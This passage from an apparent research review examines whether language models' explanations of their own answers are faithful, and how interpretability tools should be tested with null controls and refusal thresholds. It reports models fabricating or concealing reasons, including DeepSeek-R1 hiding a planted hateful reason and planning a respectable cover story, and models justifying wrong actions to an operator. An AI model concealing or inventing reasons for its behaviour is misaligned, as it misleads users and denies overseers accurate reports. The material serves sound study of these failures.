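Wu then gave 15 language models the same kind of comparison. Each model picked an answer and explained its choice. The next message thanked the model for preferring the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim about their choice in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

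The models did better than people, but their task was easier because they could reread their first answer in the conversation. When Wu had them state their choice without reasons, acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four of the 15 models. In DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false attribution. Wu concludes that some models match text instead of monitoring themselves. But even a bare "B" in the conversation showed what the model had chosen, so a model that accepted a false attribution had failed to check its earlier answer. This failure tells us little about whether the model can observe its own processing.

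In another condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice but argued for the other answer. The typical model switched to that answer about 91% of the time. This is a different failure, because a model that changes its answer under pressure may give an honest reason for the new one.

The experimenter also needs to know what the model would have chosen without being forced. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) told models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. The models did not store a choice. Every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, but the later answers were spread over all ten options. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Asking why a model had secretly chosen 3 in the first version would have meant asking about a choice it never made. A forced-answer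 test therefore needs questions that the model answers the same way in nearly every run.

### Recognizing an inserted answer

A chat model produces each new word from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier turns. An experimenter can write text into those turns, a technique called prefilling. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tends to stick with an earlier answer shown in its prompt, but that this bias largely disappears if the prompt attributes the same answer to another model.

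In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when somebody else wrote text attributed to them. They collected 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered consistently across seven wordings. They then inserted text in favour of the opposite answer, let the model continue, and asked it whether all of its earlier text was its own.

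Claude Opus 4.5 recognized between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never labeled its own text as inserted. With the most helpful prompt, it recognized 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models beforehand that text might be inserted also raised recognition but produced more false alarms.

A model's behavior can differ from its reports. When the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual answer without recognizing the insertion in 28% of cases, and recognized the insertion but went along with it in 4%. When the researchers inserted only the beginning of an answer, these figures were 12% and 28%. Models also rarely point out an insertion unprompted. In a separate test with ordinary conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever objected to an inserted turn when the user just asked them to continue. A model's failure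 to object is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect the insertion.

A high disowning rate can be just as misleading. On a set of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 disowned other models' work, but it also disowned most of its own successful work. In another test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of conversations in which the inserted turns showed serious misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues had no examples of such misbehaviour by Opus itself, so nobody knows how often it would have disowned its own. Some recognition also came from incidental formatting. One piece of software had added hidden tags to the inserted messages, and removing them substantially changed the results.

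Models also process their own text differently from inserted text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next word. Each of the five chat models they compared was less uncertain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's answers to the same questions. A model without chat training showed almost no such difference. The chat models could also report insertions when asked, but this relied on a separate mechanism that was active only just before the report. So a model may process an inserted answer differently from its own text and still explain that answer as its own.

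An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the best evidence that whether a model disowns an answer can depend on more than the visible text. When the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into Claude Opus 4.1's answer and asked about it, the model normally called the word an accident. When they also added the vector for that word's concept to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to claim it had meant to say it. The vector had no such effect when they added it after the word. The visible text was the same in every case, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations.

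### Reasons planted in the model's thinking

In another version of the test, the model writes the answer itself, but the experimenter introduces something that influences it. For instance, if every worked example in a prompt has the answer A, a model may lean toward A on the next question. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that biased prompts could change models' answers without their step-by-step reasoning mentioning the bias. But a model might not be able to detect such an influence, just as a person may not know that an item's position on a table affected their choice.

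*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave them 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", each with an item that the models almost always included, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the reasoning that explicitly told the model to leave that item out, for a reason that was either hateful (Einstein is human, and I hate humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). Afterward, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

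A language model sorted the replies into three groups. A reply counted as disclosed if it gave the planted reason as the model's own, and as fabricated if it gave some other specific reason, such as that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century. Vague replies, such as that there are many great scientists, counted as evasive. On a sample of 500, the sorting agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93.6% of the time. The table gives the disclosure rates, and all other replies were fabricated or evasive:

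| | Item still listed, hateful reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Disclosed, hateful reason | Disclosed, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an insertion, all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time, so the planted text clearly changed their answers. But some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 answers. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission that hadn't happened. Among the lists that did omit the item, its disclosure rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63%. With the same adjustment, every model's rate for hateful reasons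 is still below 20%.

These invented reasons differ from those of Wu's participants, who had no visible record of their choice, because here the real cause was in the model's own text. In one printed example, DeepSeek-R1 recalled the hateful reason in its reasoning, wrote that it "can't reveal that irrational bias", and planned a more respectable explanation. The model was concealing the reason rather than confabulating, so the test measures candour more than self-knowledge.

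The set-up may have encouraged the concealment. In the printed examples, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) told the model that the user couldn't see its reasoning. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, the researchers put the same hateful instruction in the user's message instead, and the model gave the real reason, saying that it had left out Lincoln because the user had asked it to.

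### A worked example

Three measurements help to separate these possibilities: how often the model disowns an answer, whether a judge can tell real reasons from invented ones, and how well a reason predicts the model's behaviour. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and we choose 200 applications on which it gives the same decision every time. We leave 100 decisions alone and reverse the other 100 in the record of the conversation. Then we ask the model to explain all 200. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

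The model disowns 30 of the 100 reversed decisions and 5 of the 100 that were its own, so its disowning rate is 25 percentage points higher for the decisions it should disown. It justifies the other 70 reversed decisions and 95 of its own. If an auditor initially gives a decision a 50% chance of being the model's own, a justification should raise that only to 95/165, or 58%.

A judge who doesn't know which decisions we reversed reads the justifications in pairs. Each pair has one justification for a real decision and one for a reversed decision. Both defend the same decision, so the judge can't go by the decision alone. The judge picks the real one in 39 of 70 pairs. Guessing would average 35 and typically fall between 31 and 39, so there is no sign that the judge can tell them apart. A much better score would show that the two kinds of justification differ, but not that the real ones are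 faithful, because a wrong decision may be harder to defend.

For the last measurement, we use only the model's own decisions and change the applications, for example by raising an applicant's income. The judge predicts the new decision from the original application and decision, and gets 60% right. When the judge also sees the model's reason, it gets 72% right, so the reason adds 12 points. The judge must see the original decision both times because a reason nearly always reveals it, which would itself help the judge. If we replace the reason with a different model's reason for the same decision and the judge still gets 69% right, only three of the 12 points are specific to the model we are studying. The other nine come from information about loans that any competent explainer could have given.

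### Predicting what the model does next

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a test of this kind on three small models. They paired 1,204 questions with other questions about the same passages. A judge model saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, with and without an explanation. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions:

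| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

A forced-answer test elicits reasons of the first kind, which helped least. They were less useful than a fixed template that quoted the sentence with the most effect on the answer. The researchers found that sentence by altering the passage. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit wasn't specific to the model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Much of what the judge learned was probably about the passage, such as whether it contained an answer.

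When a reason names a missing fact, researchers can test it more directly by supplying the fact. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had models choose between short profiles and say which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. One model ruled out a 1921 film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. It didn't switch when the added sentence called the film a season of Chilean football.

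The overall results were less clear. In a run with three models and four candidates, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect wasn't significant with three other models, or when the original three had six candidates. In the six-candidate run, when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence to a profile, the models chose that candidate more often if they had criticized the profile than if they hadn't mentioned it. The stated reasons may therefore reveal more about which rival the model is sensitive to than about what would change its choice.

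Rastogi also found that models give such reasons largely because they are asked to. They gave one for 20.8% of questions unprompted and for 72.5% when asked, with no change in accuracy. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the fact the model said was missing.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) had models predict their own answers. Each model answered a question, then rewrote the question so that its answer would change to a given target. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a parcel, then had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed one number, but the correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Most models hit the target less than 10% of the time on school mathematics, but usually succeeded on most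 other tasks.

Failure on the mathematics problems could come from either poor arithmetic or poor self-knowledge. Success can also be misleading. The models hit the target on these problems much more often when the earlier conversation stayed visible, perhaps because they could see which answer they were supposed to give. Researchers should therefore check predictions about a model's behaviour in a fresh conversation.

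### Explaining an error after seeing the right answer

A model can also explain a mistake convincingly without being any better at the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each one with its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal. After 603 sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model why it had made its choices.

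Models blamed the text or the task in only four of the 603 explanations. DeepSeek V4 used the word "stereotype" or a related form in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model. It also had the lowest accuracy when it saw the answers without any context (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the highest average confidence (88%). Lee concludes that the quality of a model's self-diagnosis doesn't track the quality of its judgement.

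This conclusion rests on a word count and mainly on one model, and some of the 603 explanations followed correct answers. Claude Fable 5 got everything right in at least 57 of its 96 sessions. A forced version, in which the experimenter presents false ages as the true ones, would be more informative. If the model still confessed to stereotyping, the confession would depend on being told it was wrong, not on how it had reached its answer.

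### When compliance is a fair response

One reply to all these tests is that arguing for an assigned answer is a legitimate task. Lawyers and debaters do it, and nobody calls them confused or dishonest. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, relied on this skill. To create worked examples for prompts, they took questions the model had got wrong and had it write a new explanation supporting the correct answer. On average, these explanations improved later answers more than the model's original explanations of its wrong answers did.

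They also swapped explanations between examples, so that each question came with a reason written for another. Performance was partly robust to the swaps. Some of the benefit of including an explanation in a prompt may therefore come from its presence or format, so better performance doesn't show that the explanation fits its example, let alone that it describes how a model decided.

The reply is somewhat persuasive against Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. They had language models explain to an operator the actions of a program that adjusts electricity generation. For each model, they picked 20 cases in which the program had moved output in the wrong direction and its own planner had rated an opposite action higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases,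 and Gemini did so in 19. The 95% intervals are wide (58–92% for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 76–99% for Gemini). GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also date from 2024.

Raval and colleagues prompted the explainers to give one concise sentence on why the program had chosen its action, focusing on practical implications rather than the mathematics. This wording presupposed a good reason and left little room for doubt. The explainers also received a forecast of demand but not the actual demand, so some of the errors may have been impossible to detect. Raval and colleagues acknowledge the objection that they asked for a justification and got one, and answer that real systems use prompts like this. They suggest asking instead whether the action was consistent with the observed state, but did not test this. If justifications became much rarer with the neutral question, the explainers could detect the problem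 and were following instructions. If justifications stayed common, the explainers either could not detect the problem or detected it without reporting it.

The reply defends the model's honesty, but it doesn't show that the model's reasons are good evidence of what actually happened. Even if the explainers had justified every right action, their justifications would have been weak evidence. The likelihood ratio would have been at most 1/0.8, or 1.25, for a justification from GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus, and at most 1.05 for one from Gemini.

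The reply also fails when the question is about the past. A model told to "Make the best case for rejecting this application" can write an argument without saying anything false, but "Why did you reject this application?" is a question about what happened. If the conversation shows that the model approved the application, we can fairly expect it to correct the question, because it has the evidence and enough room to mention it. The question's wording doesn't excuse a failure to do so, since nine of the 15 models in Wu's experiment nearly always rejected the false attribution even though the message was worded as if it were true. Models can also refuse without being invited to. In Lee's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to match the answers with their authors in 15 sessions, in some cases saying that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

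A model may have no way to identify a subtle bias in the prompt as the cause of its answer, so it would be unfair to expect it to give the true reason. It could still say that it doesn't know why it gave the answer, or that its explanation is a guess.

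## What follows when a method never refuses

All the methods so far return an answer to every query, but the controls reveal different faults, and sometimes none. The table lists one control for each of the eight cases.

| Method | What it always returns | What the control changed | What stayed much the same | What the control could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | A score for every pixel | The network's weights | Guided backpropagation's maps | That the correct map would also have stayed the same |
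| Class heat maps | A map for any class | The class | Guided backpropagation's maps for the most and least likely classes | That both classes depend on the same pixels |
| Probes | A classifier for any labels | The labels, to random tags for words | The accuracy of large probes | That the network never uses the real labels |
| Sparse autoencoders | A label for every feature | The language model's weights | Average labelling scores in the largest model | That training added something the scores don't measure |
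| Alignment maps | A match between an algorithm and a network | The network's weights | IIA with non-linear maps | That the trained network does implement the algorithm |
| Steering vectors | A direction for any set of text pairs | The signs of the pairs' differences | The effect, in draws that resembled the original vector | That a related concept produces the effect |
| Activation verbalizers | A description of any vector | The warm-start descriptions, from guesses to falsehoods | The reconstruction score | That a few true details earned the score |
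| Models' own reasons | A reason for any answer | The answer or its cause | Some models' readiness to defend the answer | That the model knew the cause and concealed it |

An unchanged output is a fault in some of these cases and the correct result in others, depending on why the method produced an answer. The fourth column alone is therefore not enough reason to reject every method in the table.

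### Four reasons for an answer to every query

The output alone rarely shows whether it reflects the model or the method. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange heat map may come from a flaw in either, and that people can't confidently tell which.

A method may always return an answer because its output doesn't depend on the target. Changing only the target reveals this fault if the correct answer should also change.

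Scores for judging explanations can have the same fault. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that an explanation should change when a model's internal mechanism does, even if the predictions stay the same. Several popular scores compare an explanation with a linear model's coefficients, but use only their order and signs. Any explanation therefore gets the same score for a model with coefficients 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with 0.5 and 0.3, although the features' relative importance differs.

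*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a more extreme example from physics. A simplified description of a changing system should be able to predict its own future. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, because zero stays zero, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems. It failed on all of them once the test also required the description to preserve certain measurable quantities. The paper reports a similar problem with linear CKA, a popular measure of similarity between two networks' activations. Researchers sometimes cite a high CKA in support of a particular map from one network to the other, but CKA doesn't depend on the map, so rotating the map at random ruins it without changing the score.

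Other methods, like the large probes that learned random tags, always produce an explanation because they are flexible enough to fit anything. The control is to run the whole fitting procedure, including any tuning, on a meaningless target. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), steering vectors for particular languages beat random vectors by only 0.19 to 1.29 points on one task. The paper's explanation is that the search for the best layer, strength and position can partly adapt even a random vector. Flexibility makes a high score uninformative, but a restricted version of the same method may still be useful, as the linear alignment maps were.

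The target may also be present in the network. A random network preserves information about the words in a sentence, so a probe that reads sentiment from it is correct. An experimenter can check for this by training a probe on the input vectors alone, randomizing one block of layers at a time, or choosing a label that the input words don't reveal. A positive result counts against the claim that the network learned the property, but not against the method.

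A large probe can learn random tags only if the activations identify the words, so presence and flexibility often occur together. Using a smaller probe helps separate them, as it did for Hewitt and Liang.

Finally, the interface may have no way to show a null result, as when heat maps are rescaled or every feature must be given a label. The experimenter can display the raw score or add a "nothing here" option, then try the tool on cases without the target. If it now gives null results in the right cases, the method was sound and only the interface needed repair. If it still never gives one, the cause must be one of the other three.

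### An explanation task in three parts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, much as a poll estimates the result of an election. The researcher first has to specify three things: a set of questions about the network, weighted by importance; a class of allowed explanations; and a measure of error. The risk of an explanation e is then

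risk(e) = average, over the questions, of the error between the network's answer and the answer that e predicts

For a probe, the questions are which label goes with each activation, the allowed explanations might be all linear classifiers, and the error is the classification error. For an alignment map, the questions are swaps of values between two runs. The error is 1 if the network's output differs from the algorithm's prediction and 0 otherwise, so IIA is 1 minus the risk.

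The framework distinguishes four types of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result would change with another random seed or dataset, or somebody omitted a correction, as in the salmon study.
- **Misspecification:** even the best allowed explanation fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by measuring how well a probe reads a label and reporting that the network computes it.

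Standard statistical practice can handle estimation error, and null models expose much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem because more data of the same kind won't remove it. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits rather than picking one arbitrarily.

Non-identifiability can come from underspecification or overdetermination. In underspecification, many explanations fit the available data, and nothing in the data shows which would hold elsewhere. This mainly affects methods that predict or summarize, such as heat maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and the main remedy is to allow fewer explanations. In overdetermination, the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour. This mainly affects causal methods such as ablation, and the main remedy is to ask more questions, usually by intervening on particular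 parts of the network. If some allowed explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number that do, so asking fewer questions can't make an explanation unique.

The framework doesn't by itself determine when a method should refuse. Some allowed explanation will usually have the lowest risk even if all of them are bad, so a method that reports the best one will still report something. A refusal would have to depend on how high that lowest risk is, which researchers should publish, according to the paper.

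The class of possible models also matters. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions a model might compute that match its prediction for one input. They then keep only those that would have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one. Their measure, Rademacher complexity, is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

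By this definition, a gradient is not informative about differentiable functions in general, because it fixes the slope at one point but the function can still bend freely everywhere else. It becomes informative if we know that the function is nowhere very steep or sharply curved. Similarly, SHAP values are not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth, but they become informative if we know that the tree is shallow. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region, not just at one point.

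Günther and colleagues conclude that trying to explain arbitrarily complex functions one point at a time is bound to fail. They doubt that such explanations, in their current form, would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which they cite as establishing a right to an explanation. But their definition concerns knowledge of the whole function. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can still be used to answer narrower questions about very small changes.

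### Rival views

Realists about mechanisms believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, which interpretability should discover, so an explanation is true or false, not just a useful summary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in reply that realists also need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters for them too. This is a good reply, but it doesn't refute realism. The network may implement only one algorithm even if the results of current tests fit several. Better tests may also be possible, because researchers can intervene on a network much more freely than neuroscientists can on a brain.

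Pragmatists judge explanations by how useful they are in practice. The paper treats this view favorably but warns that an empty explanation can do well on a test of usefulness that has no null model. In the language-steering study, for example, vectors for the right language scored 65.87 on mathematics problems in 12 languages, while random vectors of the same length scored 62.43. Someone who only wants a higher score can use whichever vector works without knowing why. But only the 3.44-point difference supports the claim that the right vector works because it represents the language.

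Another view is that these failures are specific to particular methods, and better methods will fix them. The paper answers that many fixes so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. Flow-NLA is an exception because it changed what a verbalizer's training rewards, but researchers still needed a controlled comparison to show that the change made a difference.

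Some philosophers of interpretability would choose among explanations by simplicity and similar criteria. The paper partly agrees because these criteria rule out some explanations, but they don't always leave only one, as the example with two copies of one signal showed. The paper also discusses a proposal by Bordt and colleagues to treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, without any causal claims. Such descriptions are enough for questions about what a network does on ordinary inputs. But saying that a component carries out a certain step means predicting what would happen if someone changed that component, which only an intervention can test.

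The paper exempts some work from its requirements, including exploratory studies meant to generate hypotheses and studies of what users understand. An exploratory tool that always produces an answer does little harm if its users treat the answers as suggestions.

### Setting a threshold for refusal

Machine learning already has a theory of when to abstain, called selective prediction. *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on classifiers that could decline to answer. The system gives each case a score and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, apply this to explanations:

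output = the prediction and its explanation, if the quality score is at least τ; otherwise, a refusal

A higher τ filters out more bad explanations but leaves more decisions to people.

A model's confidence in its prediction is a poor measure of how good the explanation is. On a dataset for telling sleep from waking, Stradiotti and colleagues found that confidence distinguished good explanations from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.24, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A classifier they trained to recognize bad explanations reached 0.77 on the same data, and between 0.67 and 0.99 across five datasets. It had an advantage because its inputs included faithfulness and stability, which also helped to define a good explanation. It also learned about quality in general, so it wouldn't necessarily reject a stable and plausible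 explanation of something that isn't there.

To limit false alarms of that kind, we can set the threshold on negative controls. Suppose a tool scores how strongly a model seems to use a certain concept. We try it on 200 models that don't use the concept and 200 that do, and count how many reach each threshold. We then apply it to 1,000 new models, of which 100 use the concept. (The numbers are invented.)

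| Threshold | Models without the concept that get a positive report | Models with the concept that get a positive report | Positive reports among 1,000 new models | Share of these that are correct | Share of refusals where the concept is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | – |
| 0.5 | 20% | 90% | 270 | 33% | 1.4% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 70% | 115 | 61% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 40% | 49 | 82% | 6.3% |

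The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose each false alarm takes a day to check. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 finds 30 more models that use the concept but adds 36 false alarms. This is worthwhile if finding another model is worth more than 1.2 days of checking. Lowering it again to 0.5 finds another 20 but adds 135 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if finding another model is worth more than 6.75 days.

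The measured rates are also uncertain. A false-alarm rate of 1%, measured as 2 cases out of 200, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. At 3.6%, the strictest threshold would produce about 32 false alarms among the new models instead of 9, and only about 55% of its positive reports would be correct. The measured rate applies to the new models only if the negative controls resemble them.

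In the secret-word task in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time without a filter. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only those with at least 80% agreement, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. The filter removed nearly all the wrong answers but also about three fifths of the right ones, leaving right answers for about 18% of all cases. These figures don't cover models without secrets.

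A threshold is only useful if the score ranks good answers above bad ones. In the forced-choice version of the task, Torrielli and colleagues found that the most confident half of each oracle's answers was at least 90% correct. By contrast, one oracle stated a confidence of 100 almost every time, so a threshold on its stated confidence would barely separate its answers. Rescaling a score can improve its calibration but not its ranking of answers.

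### Refusals that carry no information

A refusal is evidence of absence only if the tool refuses less often when the target is present. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.9 makes the tool refuse 99% of models without the concept but also 60% of models with it. If the initial estimate is a 10% chance that a model uses the concept, a refusal lowers it only to 6.3%.

Some refusals are only default answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the question is. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle was right only 50% of the time. But the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, so the logits contained useful information that its answers didn't convey. The default would have misled an auditor who took "No" to mean that the model wasn't sycophantic.

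An empty or generic answer can mislead in the same way. The oracles that Torrielli and colleagues tested sometimes wrote a generic word or nothing, but in a third to a half of those cases they could still pick the secret word from a list.

A measured effect of zero can also be an artefact. Eftekharizadeh notes that if a model always writes the most probable next word, an intervention changes the text only when it changes which word is most probable. The intervention may therefore shift the probabilities considerably without changing the text.

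An explanation that omits a cause is equally hard to interpret. In three of the models tested, a hint naming a wrong option made the model choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In most of the models tested, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to the hint. The computation that produced an explanation may have ignored the hint, or used it without the text mentioning it, and the text alone can't show which.

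A refusal is easier to interpret if the tool's makers also publish how often it finds the target in positive controls. If the tool finds 90% of such cases, a result of "not found" is useful evidence. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the target is absent or the tool missed it.

### A protocol for testing a new tool

These steps are in the order a researcher would plan them, and the researcher should complete the first four before seeing the main result.

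1. **Choose a null that removes only what the claim is about.** If the claim is that training taught the network something, use random weights. If it is that a direction represents a concept, fit another direction in the same way to scrambled labels. If it is that a map explains one class, ask for another class. Copying activations from one run into another, for example, will usually change the output whatever they represent. Eftekharizadeh therefore compares activations that carry different hints, and counts only the part of the effect that depends on which hint they carry. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) adds that the control must go through the entire analysis, including any step that selects the best results. Otherwise it will underestimate how often the method succeeds when the claim is false. Many nulls are cheap, since rotating a layer's activations at random or re-initializing one block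 of a network requires no retraining.

2. **Add a positive control.** *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested whether removing a feature from a language model's activations mainly harms the prediction of the word the feature supposedly represents. To check the test, the researchers also removed directions that they had computed from the gradient of that word's logit. In the smaller of two models, the test detected 90% of these directions. In the larger one, removing them often had the wrong relative effect, so a feature's failure there says little about the feature.

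3. **Match the size of the intervention.** Equal length doesn't ensure this, as the work on steering showed. In a fourth model, one of Eftekharizadeh's results did beat its null, but the real and null interventions turned out to differ in size. He reports the result together with this alternative explanation. For methods that don't intervene, the researcher should match whatever else could give the real case an advantage, such as the number of features or the amount of tuning.

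4. **Fix the test beforehand.** This includes the measure, the null, the number of null draws and the threshold for refusal. Eftekharizadeh builds each method on one part of the data, makes the remaining choices on another, and analyses the last part once. He also chooses the layer before seeing where the intervention works. Luo and colleagues kept a record of every failed or aborted run. Reporting every hypothesis matters too, as *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) shows. Of its 141 hypotheses, about 40 had positive results, roughly 27 of those survived a first null, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one. A reader who saw only the 40 would have a very different impression.

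5. **Report the size of the effect over the null.** Suppose a tool has to pick the right explanation from 100 options and succeeds 90% of the time. If it would pick the same option in only 1% of cases where the claim is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.01, or 90. But if the wrong options are easy to eliminate and the rate in false cases is 10%, the ratio is only 9. *Phantom Evidence* recommends reporting the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the rate in false cases. Here it is 10, not 100.

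6. **Test a consequence of the claim.** Beating the null doesn't establish everything that a label implies. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labelled each autoencoder feature with the next word that was unusually common where the feature fired. This test rejected all 16 null features. But when the researchers removed the features that had passed, only 45% had the expected effect on that word, compared with 0.5% of similarly active features with other labels. The labels were therefore informative, but more than half didn't pass this causal test. A lack of sensitivity probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because in the model where the positive control worked, the figure was 40%. The result also depends on the consequence chosen. When the researchers instead activated features where they were normally silent, 65% had the expected effect.
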